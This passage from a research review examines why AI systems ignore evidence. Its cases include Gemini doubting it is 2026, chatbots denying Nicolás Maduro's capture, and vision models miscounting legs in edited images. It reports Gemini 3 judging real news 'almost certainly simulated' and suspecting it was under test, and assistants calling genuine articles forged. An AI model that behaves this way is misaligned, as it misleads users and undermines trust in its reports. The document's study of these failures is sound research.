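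Invented numbers on the logarithmic scale from the horse example can illustrate how this could work. Positive values favour 2025. A strong belief in 2024 contributes −3, and the user's material contributes at most +2 because it might be forged. The sum is −1, so the model stays with 2024. Search results worth +4 raise the sum to +3, and the model accepts 2025.

In this example the model gives the evidence its full weight, but its prior is wrong. Developers release a model months after its training data ends, and people then use it for months or years. A model that took this into account would start with odds of perhaps 20 to 1 that the last year of its data was over (+1.3), before seeing any article. Unlike the expectation that horses have four legs, which is right for almost every real horse, the belief that it was still 2024 was wrong in every conversation after Gemini 3's release. One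 exchange is not enough to tell whether the model also gave the evidence too little weight.

An earlier Gemini model made a similar mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, a user found that the model described dates in 2025 as far in the future in its reasoning and blamed the computer's clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised but still described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

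### News the assistant did not look up

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, Brian Barrett, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation might have caused confusion. The AI search service Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

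*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. But when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers instead blame inconsistent decisions about when to search.

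Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants rely on an automated system to decide which questions need it. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and therefore devoted fewer resources to the answer.

Marcus found that ChatGPT had stopped making the mistake within a couple of hours and suspects that OpenAI patched it. A patch could also explain the Tow Center's result. The model had a search tool that could have found the news, so old training data only partly explains the mistake.

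If the assistant did not search, it had no evidence of the capture beyond the user's question. Its denial would then resemble a description of an image that was never attached, rather than prior dominance. A model whose data ended in September 2024 had good reason to consider the capture unlikely, but no basis for stating that nothing of the kind had happened in the following 16 months. It should have said that it could not tell without searching.

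In another test on 5 January, ChatGPT came closer to rejecting evidence it had. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but presented them as speculation. In later answers, it wrote that Donald Trump was not the sitting president and that the capture was fictitious. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the event. The report is unclear about whether ChatGPT searched before each answer, so some of these errors may also have come from not searching.

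A larger study suggests that failing to find the evidence is the more common problem with ordinary news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports. The best four answered 90–96% correctly. More than 70% of all errors occurred because a chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always answered correctly.

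Accuracy was 51–61% in a separate test without search, and 89–97% with search. But the questions were mostly about details such as the host city of peace talks, where a model has little reason to expect a particular answer. The questions also included the current date. The study is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots handle news that contradicts a strong belief.

### Correct answers from news treated as fiction

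Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were among the most accurate chatbots in that study, but a model can answer correctly without accepting the current date. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War, and it correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had compared the news reports it found to satire or an alternate reality, because they came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. When the same user asked about the leading language models, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in its reasoning as speculative, although both existed.

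Another question was about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House. In its reasoning, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that it was being tested. It took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. It still planned to answer as if the results were real.

Bayes' rule shows why more search results may not help. Articles dated 2026 are strong evidence against an ordinary conversation in 2024, but a convincing test that simulates 2026 would contain the same articles as a real conversation in 2026. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore about 1. If the model starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a test, a hundred more articles leave the odds at about 10 to 1, whatever the weight *a*.

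The answer about Hegseth followed the evidence, so it was not a case of prior dominance. The false belief appeared only in the reasoning, where it mainly wasted effort. But such a belief can also affect an answer. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered whether the user wanted predictions. A grader that reasoned this way might also mistake an up-to-date answer key for fiction.

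*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model often believes it is being evaluated when it is not. It also notes that Google shows users a lightly summarised version of the reasoning, so published excerpts may differ from what the model wrote. The user who published the examples above chose them to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often it occurs.

### Changing the responses while keeping the prompts

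Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated where this disbelief comes from. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team trained pretrained Gemini models with supervised fine-tuning alone. On a range of safety tests, these models behaved much like the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. This made the fine-tuning data a natural place to look for the cause of unwanted behaviour.

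Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) measured date disbelief by asking models to summarise 800 documents dated 2026. A language model then judged whether each response, including its reasoning, expressed doubt that the year was 2026.

The researchers trained separate copies of a pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, but with different responses. The prompts came from the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the disbelief. One copy learned from the original responses in that data, which two other open models had written. Each of the others learned from responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The model that writes the responses is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*.

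The student expressed doubt about the date when it was trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it was trained on Olmo's. Since the pretrained model and the prompts were the same, the responses must have caused the difference. Across the named teachers, students tended to show more disbelief when their teacher showed more, but always less than the teacher itself.

The team also trained students on random mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's responses, and disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The researchers then looked for responses that affected disbelief more than others, and found them among the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date.

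| Responses to the 734 date-related prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 prompts | Did the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | no |
| Gemini | Olmo | yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | no |
| prompts deleted | Gemini | yes, almost as much as before |
| prompts deleted | Olmo | no |

Gemini's responses to 7% of the prompts were therefore enough to cause the disbelief, and replacing those responses prevented it. Deleting the same prompts hardly helped when the remaining responses came from Gemini.

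A likely reason is that replacement gives the student hundreds of examples from Olmo of how to handle dates without doubting them, while deletion only removes the clearest bad examples. After deletion, the student has to infer how to treat a date from the remaining responses. The last two rows of the table suggest that those responses matter. With the date-related prompts gone, the student still doubted the date if the remaining responses came from Gemini, but not if they came from Olmo.

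Google DeepMind offers two explanations for how the remaining responses pass on the trait. The responses may contain milder examples that the filter missed, or training on them may make the student behave more generally like the kind of assistant that would write them, including in how it treats dates. The experiment does not distinguish between the two.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same initial weights, but the trait passed from one to the other. This counts against *subliminal learning* as the explanation, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated text because both models started from the same initial weights.

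Date disbelief does not seem to come mainly from training responses that mention simulations, either. For 2,327 prompts, a language model judged that Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned possibly being in a simulation. Swapping or deleting those responses affected date disbelief no more than would be expected from how many there were.

The experiment shows that a student can inherit the disbelief, but not how the teacher acquired it. An older model, which was right to treat 2025 as the future, may have written training responses for a newer one, but the researchers did not trace the trait back that far. They used only one student model for the swaps and describe the work as informal and preliminary.

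Other companies' models may have the same problem. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test and found date disbelief in two of Google's open Gemma models, but not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

### The stated year and the year implied by grammar

Other experiments help explain what pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year models treat as current. They asked models for the year directly, and they had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". If the next word is "was", the model treats 1960 as past. The year implied by the model's grammar is the first one for which "is", "are" or "will" becomes more likely than "was" or "were".

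In 13 pretrained models, the year implied by the models' grammar differed from the end of the training data by only about ten months on average. The year the models stated directly depended more on fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the small OLMo 2 models gave inconsistent answers. Afterwards they consistently answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added 200 to every year in that data, the 1-billion-parameter model answered 2223, but its grammar still implied 2022.

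An instruction stating the current year had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers tried every year from 1900 to 2250 on a version of the small model that had seen such instructions in training. It repeated the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its grammar matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Of the newer and larger models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, repeating the year 100% of the time and matching it in grammar 53.3% of the time.

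An assistant might therefore state that it is 2026 while still processing 2026 as the future, which would fit the excerpts from Gemini's reasoning. But van Adrichem and colleagues did not test Gemini, and most of their target years were decades or centuries away from the training data. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to move a model's assumed date forward by a year or two.

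The grammar results also help to interpret the DeepMind experiment. Pretraining gives a model a sense of when its data ends, but the student trained on Olmo's responses did not doubt the date. Old pretraining data alone is therefore not enough to make a model reject evidence of a later year, and its response depends at least partly on fine-tuning.

### When models accept a document that contradicts them

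*ClashEval*, the 2024 study of true and false documents, tested the same conflict with facts other than the date. Models tended to resist implausible documents, including some in which Wu and colleagues had changed a name such as Bob Green to Blob Lawnface.

The models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answers. Each 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Both effects would make an assistant slow to accept a surprising event or a date it considers impossible. Both are consistent with Bayes' rule, so neither is necessarily an error.

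Newer models accept most statements that contradict what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a sentence containing a false answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

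Karpathy's conversation was more like the second condition, because Gemini had already insisted that the year was 2024 when he showed it the articles. A model may be more resistant to contrary evidence once it has stated an answer. But the prompt in that condition also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which could account for some of the drop.

Familiar facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular. Other instructions had a larger effect. The models followed the false sentence nearly 100% of the time when Jeripity Venkata told them to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

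These results make it unlikely that Gemini rejected Karpathy's evidence because current models generally resist contrary information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the model that mistook 2025 for a clock error, accepted 97.6% of the false sentences when they came before the question. Disbelief about the date seems to be a more specific tendency, as the DeepMind experiment also suggests.

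### Whether suspicion protects against deception

Assistants have good reason to doubt some of what users tell them. When Suzgun and colleagues slipped small false details into questions about real news, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. An attacker can also trigger a model's hidden harmful behaviour by manipulating which year the model treats as current, according to earlier research cited by van Adrichem and colleagues.

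How suspicious an assistant should be of evidence depends on how often that evidence is false. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out that 89% of the records in *ClashEval* contain an altered document, so the total score rewards a system for ignoring documents. When most documents were false, the paper's own method, tested with Llama-3.1-8B, beat every other method that read them, but it did worse than simply reading them when at least half were true. Ordinary search results about the date are almost always right, so a level of suspicion that scores well on *ClashEval* would be far too high for them.

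A model can be better at resisting false documents without also resisting true ones more. In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus kept its own answer in 59% of the cases where only that answer was right, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, but both models followed the document about 90% of the time when only the document was right. In the Karpathy exchange, by contrast, Gemini claimed to see signs of forgery in genuine articles.

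Maduro's capture was real, but EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that Google's AI tools had produced some of the viral pictures of it, and PolitiFact found signs of AI generation in images and videos of the supposed celebrations. An assistant would have been right to reject those pictures, but a fake photograph of an event is weak evidence that the event did not happen, and a search for independent reports would have confirmed the capture.

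## Whether these failures share a cause

Google DeepMind's experiment traced one system's disbelief about the date to the responses it had learned from, but a vision model may give a five-legged horse four legs for an unrelated reason. Four explanations could apply to any of the cases:

- *Lost evidence*: the evidence disappears before the system can use it, for example because the image encoder drops the fifth leg.
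- *Unused evidence*: the evidence is available inside the model but has too little effect on the answer.
- *Weak training pressure*: the expected answer was nearly always right in training, so the model had little reason to learn to read the input.
- *Learned distrust*: training taught the model to treat surprising input as a mistake or a trick.

Lost and unused evidence describe what happens inside a model as it answers, while weak pressure and learned distrust describe how the model came to work that way. The same error can therefore have an explanation of each kind. For example, a model might not use the evidence of a fifth leg because its training rarely required it to count legs.

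### Redrawing the picture from the model's activations

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct the picture from a vision-language model's internal state to test whether the visual evidence had been lost. In such a model, the visual tokens pass through every layer of the language model along with the words. The researchers trained a small network and an image generator to turn these tokens' activations after the last layer back into a picture, without changing the vision-language model.

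They trained the generator only on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to draw a fifth leg unless the activations contained one. Then they gave it activations from the pictures of altered animals that Vo and colleagues had made. The three models tested, small versions of Gemma 4, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3.5, got almost none of these leg counts right. But two people who counted the legs in the redrawn pictures found the altered number in 93.4% of samples for Qwen2.5-VL and 97.8% for the other two. Redrawn pictures from tests of colour, size and weight kept the altered attribute in 92–98% of cases.

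This nearly rules out the possibility that the model lost the visual evidence in these pictures. The visual tokens come before the question, so their final state can contain only information that was in their earlier states. If the fifth leg is still represented after the last layer, it was also represented in every earlier layer, where it was available to the tokens that follow.

However, a model shown a picture of five legs still has to count them, and another result from the same study suggests that this step matters. Li and colleagues gave the models each altered fact either as a picture or as a sentence, and asked them once to rely on it and once to ignore it. On counting questions, the models got both answers right 60.4% of the time with the sentence, which states the number, and 2.8% of the time with the picture. The researchers attribute such differences between tasks to how easily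 a model can access the visual evidence. In some of the cases where they say a model didn't use the evidence, it may therefore never have counted.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) addresses this gap with small classifiers trained to predict the correct count from a model's activations. These often reached their best performance by the fifth or tenth layer, while classifiers trained to predict the model's actual answer did best only in the final layers. The paper concludes that the model has the right count long before it forms an answer. But the classifiers are small neural networks trained on the task, so they may do part of the counting themselves.

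Models can also fail to use evidence when no strong prior competes with it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that, for 33.3% of one benchmark's questions about artistic style, the correct information was present in the language model but did not reach the output. It also found artefacts in the later layers that worsened the models' perception, so some visual information may degrade as it passes through the language model.

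Lost evidence is still a good explanation for errors about fine detail. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which image encoders discarded textures and small objects, and they limit their own claim to coarse attributes.

### Attention to the parts that need counting

In each layer, a language model updates a token's activations with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. These weights are called *attention*, and each layer has several *attention heads* that each calculate their own weights. A model's visual tokens could encode the fifth leg, and the model could still give those tokens too little weight when it answers.

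Alzahrani and colleagues marked the region containing the parts to be counted in the edited pictures in *CounterCount*, and measured how much attention it received from the last token before the answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the region received 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, it received 19.6% more. This is only a correlation. Some pictures may both attract more attention to the relevant parts and be easier to count.

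The researchers therefore directly increased the attention on the marked region. In selected heads, they multiplied its weight by two or three, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. If the legs had 5% of the attention, doubling their weight would give them 0.10/1.05, or about 9.5%. In some settings, they also hid the rest of the picture. Across 14 open-weight models, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.0 points.

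The picture contained nothing new, so at least some of the evidence must already have been available to the model, although the marked region told it where to look. The gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and edited pictures, and it is a best case, because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings for each model and kept the one that worked best. Either low attention explains only a little of the failure, or this way of raising attention is too crude.

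In another experiment, they kept the parts to be counted sharp and blurred everything else. This raised accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered the share of answers giving the usual count by 4.8 points. Blurring makes the animal harder to recognise without hiding its legs, so the result suggests that recognising the animal prompts the usual number. The effect may be limited because a leg or a feather often shows what kind of animal it belongs to.

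### Swapping activations between two runs

*Activation patching* can show which parts of a model affect which of two answers it gives. Researchers run the model twice on the same picture, with prompts that call for different answers. They then repeat one run but replace its activations at one point in the model with those from the other run. If the answer changes to match the other run, the inserted activations carried something that affects the answer.

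Li and colleagues used the prompts "Consider only the image" and "Ignore the image". Without fine-tuning, models rarely obeyed both, so the researchers first fine-tuned six models to follow them. Swapping the output of the attention heads at the last token changed the answer only within a band of at most 12 layers in the middle to upper part of each network.

They then looked for a single direction in the activations that controls the choice. An activation vector *h* has one component along a chosen direction *u* (a vector of length 1) and a remainder that is unaffected by changes along *u*. Setting the component along *u* to a fixed number *c* gives

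new vector = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

The researchers trained *u* so that one value of *c* makes a model follow the image and another makes it follow its prior. They then applied *u* to the original models, with no instruction in the prompt. The models gave the right answer in both modes for 37.7% of the pairs, compared with 14.7% when they had instructions but no change to their activations. Using a random direction instead of *u* gave 5.9%.

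Because *c* takes the same two values for every question, it cannot supply the individual answers, so it must affect which source the model uses. This is good evidence that both answers were available inside the model in many cases. It is weaker evidence about how the original models decide, because the researchers found the direction by training for this effect.

### Whether the image or the prior is the default

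*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also uses patching, but its conclusion seems to contradict that of *CounterCount*. In its account, models follow the image by default and need extra processing to answer from memory.

The study uses 469 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. Five models answered two questions about each picture: what colour the object in it is, and what colour that kind of object usually is. The models named the usual colour at least 91.7% of the time when the picture showed the object in that colour, but only 17.7–55.7% of the time when the object was recoloured, often giving the colour shown instead.

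Patching identified 2.5–4.8% of attention heads as strongly affecting the choice between the two colours. The researchers then *ablated* these heads by setting their output to zero. This changed 68–96% of answers about the usual colour but only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the visible colour. The models therefore needed these heads to answer from memory but could mostly report the visible colour without them.

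The findings disagree partly because the studies tested different attributes. Li and colleagues found that untrained models relied more on the image for colour and size but more on their priors for counts and weight. Counting takes more steps than recognising a colour.

The selection of examples matters too. The patching and ablation results in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* include only pictures where the model answered both questions correctly. This excludes every picture where a model gave the usual colour when asked about the visible one, which is the kind of error *CounterCount* measures. For the smallest Qwen model, at most 17.7% of the pictures could qualify.

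The heads may also respond partly to the word "usually" rather than to a conflict between the picture and memory. To check, the researchers kept the question the same and compared ordinary and recoloured pictures. Ablating the heads they found this way changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about visible colour, depending on the model. In some models, then, reporting the visible colour also depends on particular heads, so it differs less from reporting the remembered colour than the main result suggests.

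The pattern extends beyond colour. On pictures of unusual scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, ablation changed 38–59% of answers from memory but only 4–14% of answers about the picture. However, each model had only 17 to 33 suitable examples, and none of these tests involved counting.

Studies also disagree about whether remembered or visual information takes effect first inside a model. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which introduced the recoloured pictures, predictions begin with the remembered answer and shift to the visible one in the middle to late layers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found that visual information took effect 3 to 19 layers earlier than remembered information. Both could be right if visual information copied from a layer in one run can change another run's answer, even though the visible colour only becomes the leading answer in the first run at a later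 layer.

The same attention heads may not be responsible in every case. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises earlier research on text, which found that heads favouring the supplied context and heads favouring memory could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Heads identified using images of blue strawberries may therefore not play the same role when a model processes an image of a five-legged horse.

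### Images that models fail to ignore

When told to ignore the picture of the red watermelon, models often still answer red. If they simply leaned towards their priors, they would answer green. The red answers suggest that they instead have poor control over which source they use.

The averages Li and colleagues report for six untrained models can be used to estimate how much each problem contributes. The models preferred the image's answer in 45.7% of cases when told to consider only the image, and in 31.1% when told to ignore it. Reversing the instruction therefore changed the share by only 14.6 percentage points.

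The models followed both instructions correctly for 14.7% of the pairs. Together with the earlier figures, this implies that they preferred the prior's answer under both instructions in about 54% of the pairs, and the image's answer under both in about 31%.

The models in this test leaned towards the prior on average, following it more often than the image. But the lean varied, and in most pairs the instruction made no difference. In the formula with the weight *a* on the evidence, "Ignore the image" should set *a* to 0, and "Consider only the image" should remove the prior from the sum. For about 85% of the pairs, at least one of these changes did not happen or was too small to matter.

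The models were about as bad at ignoring sentences as they were at ignoring pictures. When told to give the prior's answer, they did so in 69.5% of cases with sentences and 68.9% with pictures. They were much better at following sentences (73.9%) than pictures (45.7%), which fits the idea that getting an answer out of a picture is a separate difficulty.

Training can improve a model's control over which of the two sources it uses. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,136 examples with both kinds of instruction, the share of pairs in which both answers were right rose from 14.7% to 52.7%. The examples covered things like what surrounds an object, but the models also improved on colour and, to a lesser extent, on counting. Their original training had apparently done little to encourage switching between the sources.

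### How training can leave an input unread

A strong prior can weaken the training pressure to use the input, just as questions that give away their answers do. If the prior already predicts an example's label, the loss is low without the input, and using the input can reduce it only slightly.

A hypothetical training set contains 100 clear, correctly labeled pictures of animals. In 95 of them, the animal has the usual number of legs, and in five it has one extra. A model that makes no use of the pictures minimizes its average loss by always giving the usual number a probability of 95% and one extra leg a probability of 5%. Its loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, on each ordinary picture and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, on each exception, for an average of about 0.20.

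Now suppose that the visible number of legs starts to have a small influence on the answer. In a simple model of this kind (logistic regression), each picture pulls towards more influence in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. That is 0.05 for an ordinary picture and 0.95 for an exception, so the average pull is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

If the usual number were right only half the time, the pull would be 0.5, more than five times as strong. In general, the pull is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of labels that follow the prior.

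| Labels that follow the prior | Accuracy without looking | Loss without looking | Initial pull towards looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.095 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 0.020 |

If counting were easy, even a weak incentive would, with enough training, teach the model in this example to look at the image, because looking reduces its loss to almost zero. But counting legs is harder than recognising a horse, and memorising five exceptions may be easier for a large model than learning to count. Training examples about many other subjects also have competing effects on the same weights.

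The same argument predicts that a model will neglect any input that the rest of the input makes redundant, whether or not pictures or priors about the world are involved. In robotics, the redundant input can be the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes robot control models trained on data in which the scene almost determines the task, so a model can often choose the right movement from the camera image alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that the robot models it tested still performed well in standard tests without the written instruction. When given an instruction for a different task, the models tended to carry out the task they knew from training. Their training resembles that of a model that recites leg counts, except that they neglect the words instead of the picture.

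### Experiments that change the training data

The most direct evidence for weak training pressure comes from experiments with text. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked three language models of about 7 billion parameters during instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They gave the models passages that contradicted well-known facts at intervals during the tuning and measured how often the answers followed the passage.

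For Llama 2, this share rose from 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to about 35%, still above where it started, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared with all three models and three training datasets.

In this explanation, training examples differ in whether the model needs the passage to answer the question. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument she played, the model needs the passage. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may be able to answer from memory. Early in training, examples like Emmy's have a high loss, so they account for most of the changes to the model, and it learns to use the passage. Once it can do so, their loss is low, and more of the remaining loss comes from examples like Einstein's. The model can reduce that loss by relying more on memory. Goyal and colleagues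 proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer model, under certain assumptions.

They tested other explanations. When they removed examples that mentioned countries or capitals, reliance on the passage still fell in a test about capitals, so new facts learned during training were not the cause. It also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a passage, about 30% of the data. But when they removed the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the passage, the decline almost disappeared. The smaller dataset alone probably doesn't explain this, because cutting the data to 30% had not prevented the decline. The same filter also worked on a reading-comprehension dataset.

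Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related effect without any conflict between text and memory. They hid a sentence in a long passage and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the models did worse after instruction tuning, but they recovered when the researchers removed the markers that label the user's and assistant's turns. The models had therefore kept the ability to find the sentence, and the chat format suppressed it. Llama 2 13B, for example, recalled 92.1% of the keywords with the markers and 95.8% without them.

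With the markers, the models gave less attention to the user's text. Raising that attention partly restored Llama 2 13B's performance, to 93.8%, but slightly lowered its score on a reading task that also required arithmetic. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduced attention to the training data, in which they found few examples that depended on the user's text.

These models are all old and fairly small, and newer ones follow most passages that contradict them. More recent experiments suggest that the mechanism still operates. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with different amounts of supporting text. Training with more text made the models better at using correct text later, but generally worse when the text was missing or wrong. Training therefore determines how much a model relies on its input, and a level of reliance that helps in one situation can hurt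 in another.

### Whether the same pressure acts on vision models

Reinforcement learning for vision models often rewards answers that a model can give without using the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), one copy of a model was trained on questions with their real images, another without images and a third with a plain grey canvas. When tested with real images, the first copy gained 23.8 percentage points, the second 13.7 and the third 12.5. More than half of the improvement therefore did not require real images in training.

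Better formatting does not explain this, since the shares were similar on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. The blind-trained models gained at most 5 points when the test images were also missing, so they were still using images. Training without images seems to have improved how the models used visual information they could already read.

*Watch and Learn* (2026) changed the training data more directly. In its task, a model works out a rule from a few example images with answers, then applies it to a new image. Training raised accuracy by 8.1 to 18.0 points across three models when the written instruction left out the rule, so that the model had to study the examples. The gain was much smaller when the instruction stated the rule, which removed most of the reason to study them. This is good evidence that redundant text can stop a model from learning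 to use images, although the study did not test pictures that contradict common knowledge.

A model trained to rely on its input when answering from text may also do so with images. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) trained language models on responses preceded by relevant text, without training them to reproduce that text. Llama 3.1 trained this way scored 72.3% on questions whose passages conflicted with its knowledge, compared with 60.7% after ordinary instruction tuning. The researchers then built vision-language models from both versions, using identical visual training. The model built from the context-trained version invented fewer details about pictures, scoring 71.7 compared with 66.5 on one test, but only 87.7 compared with 87.3 on another.

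However, the training also made the language models gradually forget some of what they knew. The resulting weaker prior could explain the improvement on images even if the models did not learn to rely on the input in general.

For reward models, the evidence is less direct. Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, 2026) note that most earlier fixes penalise particular shortcuts, such as a preference for long answers, without encouraging the model to use the question. Their method trains a second network to recover the meaning of the question from the answer and uses that network's errors as an additional training signal. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. This fits the idea that ordinary comparisons do too little to make a reward model use the question, but the improvement does not prove that this caused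 the problem.

### Telling distrust from inattention

Developers sometimes have a good reason to train a model to rely less on its input. Goyal and colleagues cite a method that trains a model to answer from its own knowledge when the supplied text may be unreliable. When tested on text that conflicts with its knowledge, a model trained this way could give the same answers as one that never learned to use the text.

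A model's written output can help show whether it missed the evidence or noticed it and rejected it. Gemini called genuine news articles fake, and GPT-4o wrote that an answer key was wrong before overruling it. Both had clearly read the evidence. A vision model that answers "four" without comment gives no sign that it noticed the fifth leg.

Even an explicit objection to a false answer key does not prove that training taught the model distrust, since the model may object simply because it knows the facts. Sun and colleagues found in *Task Matters* that conflicts between a text and a model's knowledge had little effect on tasks that require little knowledge. Comparing an answer with a key should be such a task, so graders that fail at it may be treating it as a question about the facts. Of these cases, only the date experiment changed the training responses and kept everything else the same,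 which researchers would have to do to separate learned distrust from strong knowledge.

### The explanations case by case

In the table, "shown" means an experiment or measurement directly supports the explanation in at least one model. "Plausible" means the results fit the explanation but don't rule out others. "Untested" means no experiment has addressed the question, even if the explanation seems unlikely.

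Unused evidence is the explanation with support in the most cases, but it is not a common cause, because systems neglect evidence for different reasons. A monitor may find an error and then approve it because someone supplied a false answer, while a vision model may neglect the image because it recalls the usual number of legs. Weak training pressure could explain several of the failures, but the experiments that test it directly have so far used contradictory passages and other visual tasks rather than the cases in the table.

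For missing images, the first column means that there was no picture to use. The unused evidence is any sign that an image is blank or unrelated, which strong models can often detect when asked to check. For verbalisers, "shown" means that oracles had a secret word in their internal states but did not report it.

| Case | Evidence lost or absent | Evidence unused | Weak training pressure | Learned distrust |
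|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in edited images | plausible for fine detail | shown | plausible | untested |
| Describing missing images | shown | shown | plausible | untested |
| Reward models | untested | plausible | plausible | untested |
| Graders with an answer key | untested | shown | plausible | plausible |
| Monitors | plausible | shown | untested | untested |
| Activation verbalisers | plausible | shown | plausible | untested |
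| Assistants and the date | plausible when they do not search | shown | untested | shown |

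## Whether the same fixes work across systems

Researchers have tried some of the same fixes on several kinds of system. The results often differ, partly because systems neglect their evidence for different reasons.

### Warnings and stricter instructions

The simplest fix is to warn the model that the input may be unusual. Alzahrani and colleagues told models to count only what they saw and added a warning to the counting questions: "Some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic." Average accuracy on the edited images rose by 4.3 percentage points to 53.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so the accuracy gap between them shrank by only about a tenth. People scored 97.5% on the edited images without the warning and 97.8% with it.

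A stricter instruction helped more with GPT-4o as a grader. Lee and colleagues told it to base its verdict only on the answer key, and also tried three other prompt changes. The table shows the accuracy gap between original and swapped keys, in percentage points.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
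| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the key | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Written reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The instruction removed 30–40% of the gap for random swaps but less than two points for plausible ones. It may mainly stop the grader from treating a bizarre key as a data error, which would not help when the key looks reasonable. Even with the instruction, the gap on science questions was 34.1 points, which is far too large for a grader that only has to compare two answers.

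In tests by Asadi and colleagues, a similar instruction to rely on the visual evidence led models to describe nonexistent images more often, probably because it implies that there is an image to look at. Asking models to check the image first worked much better in tests by Miah and colleagues.

### Reasoning before the answer

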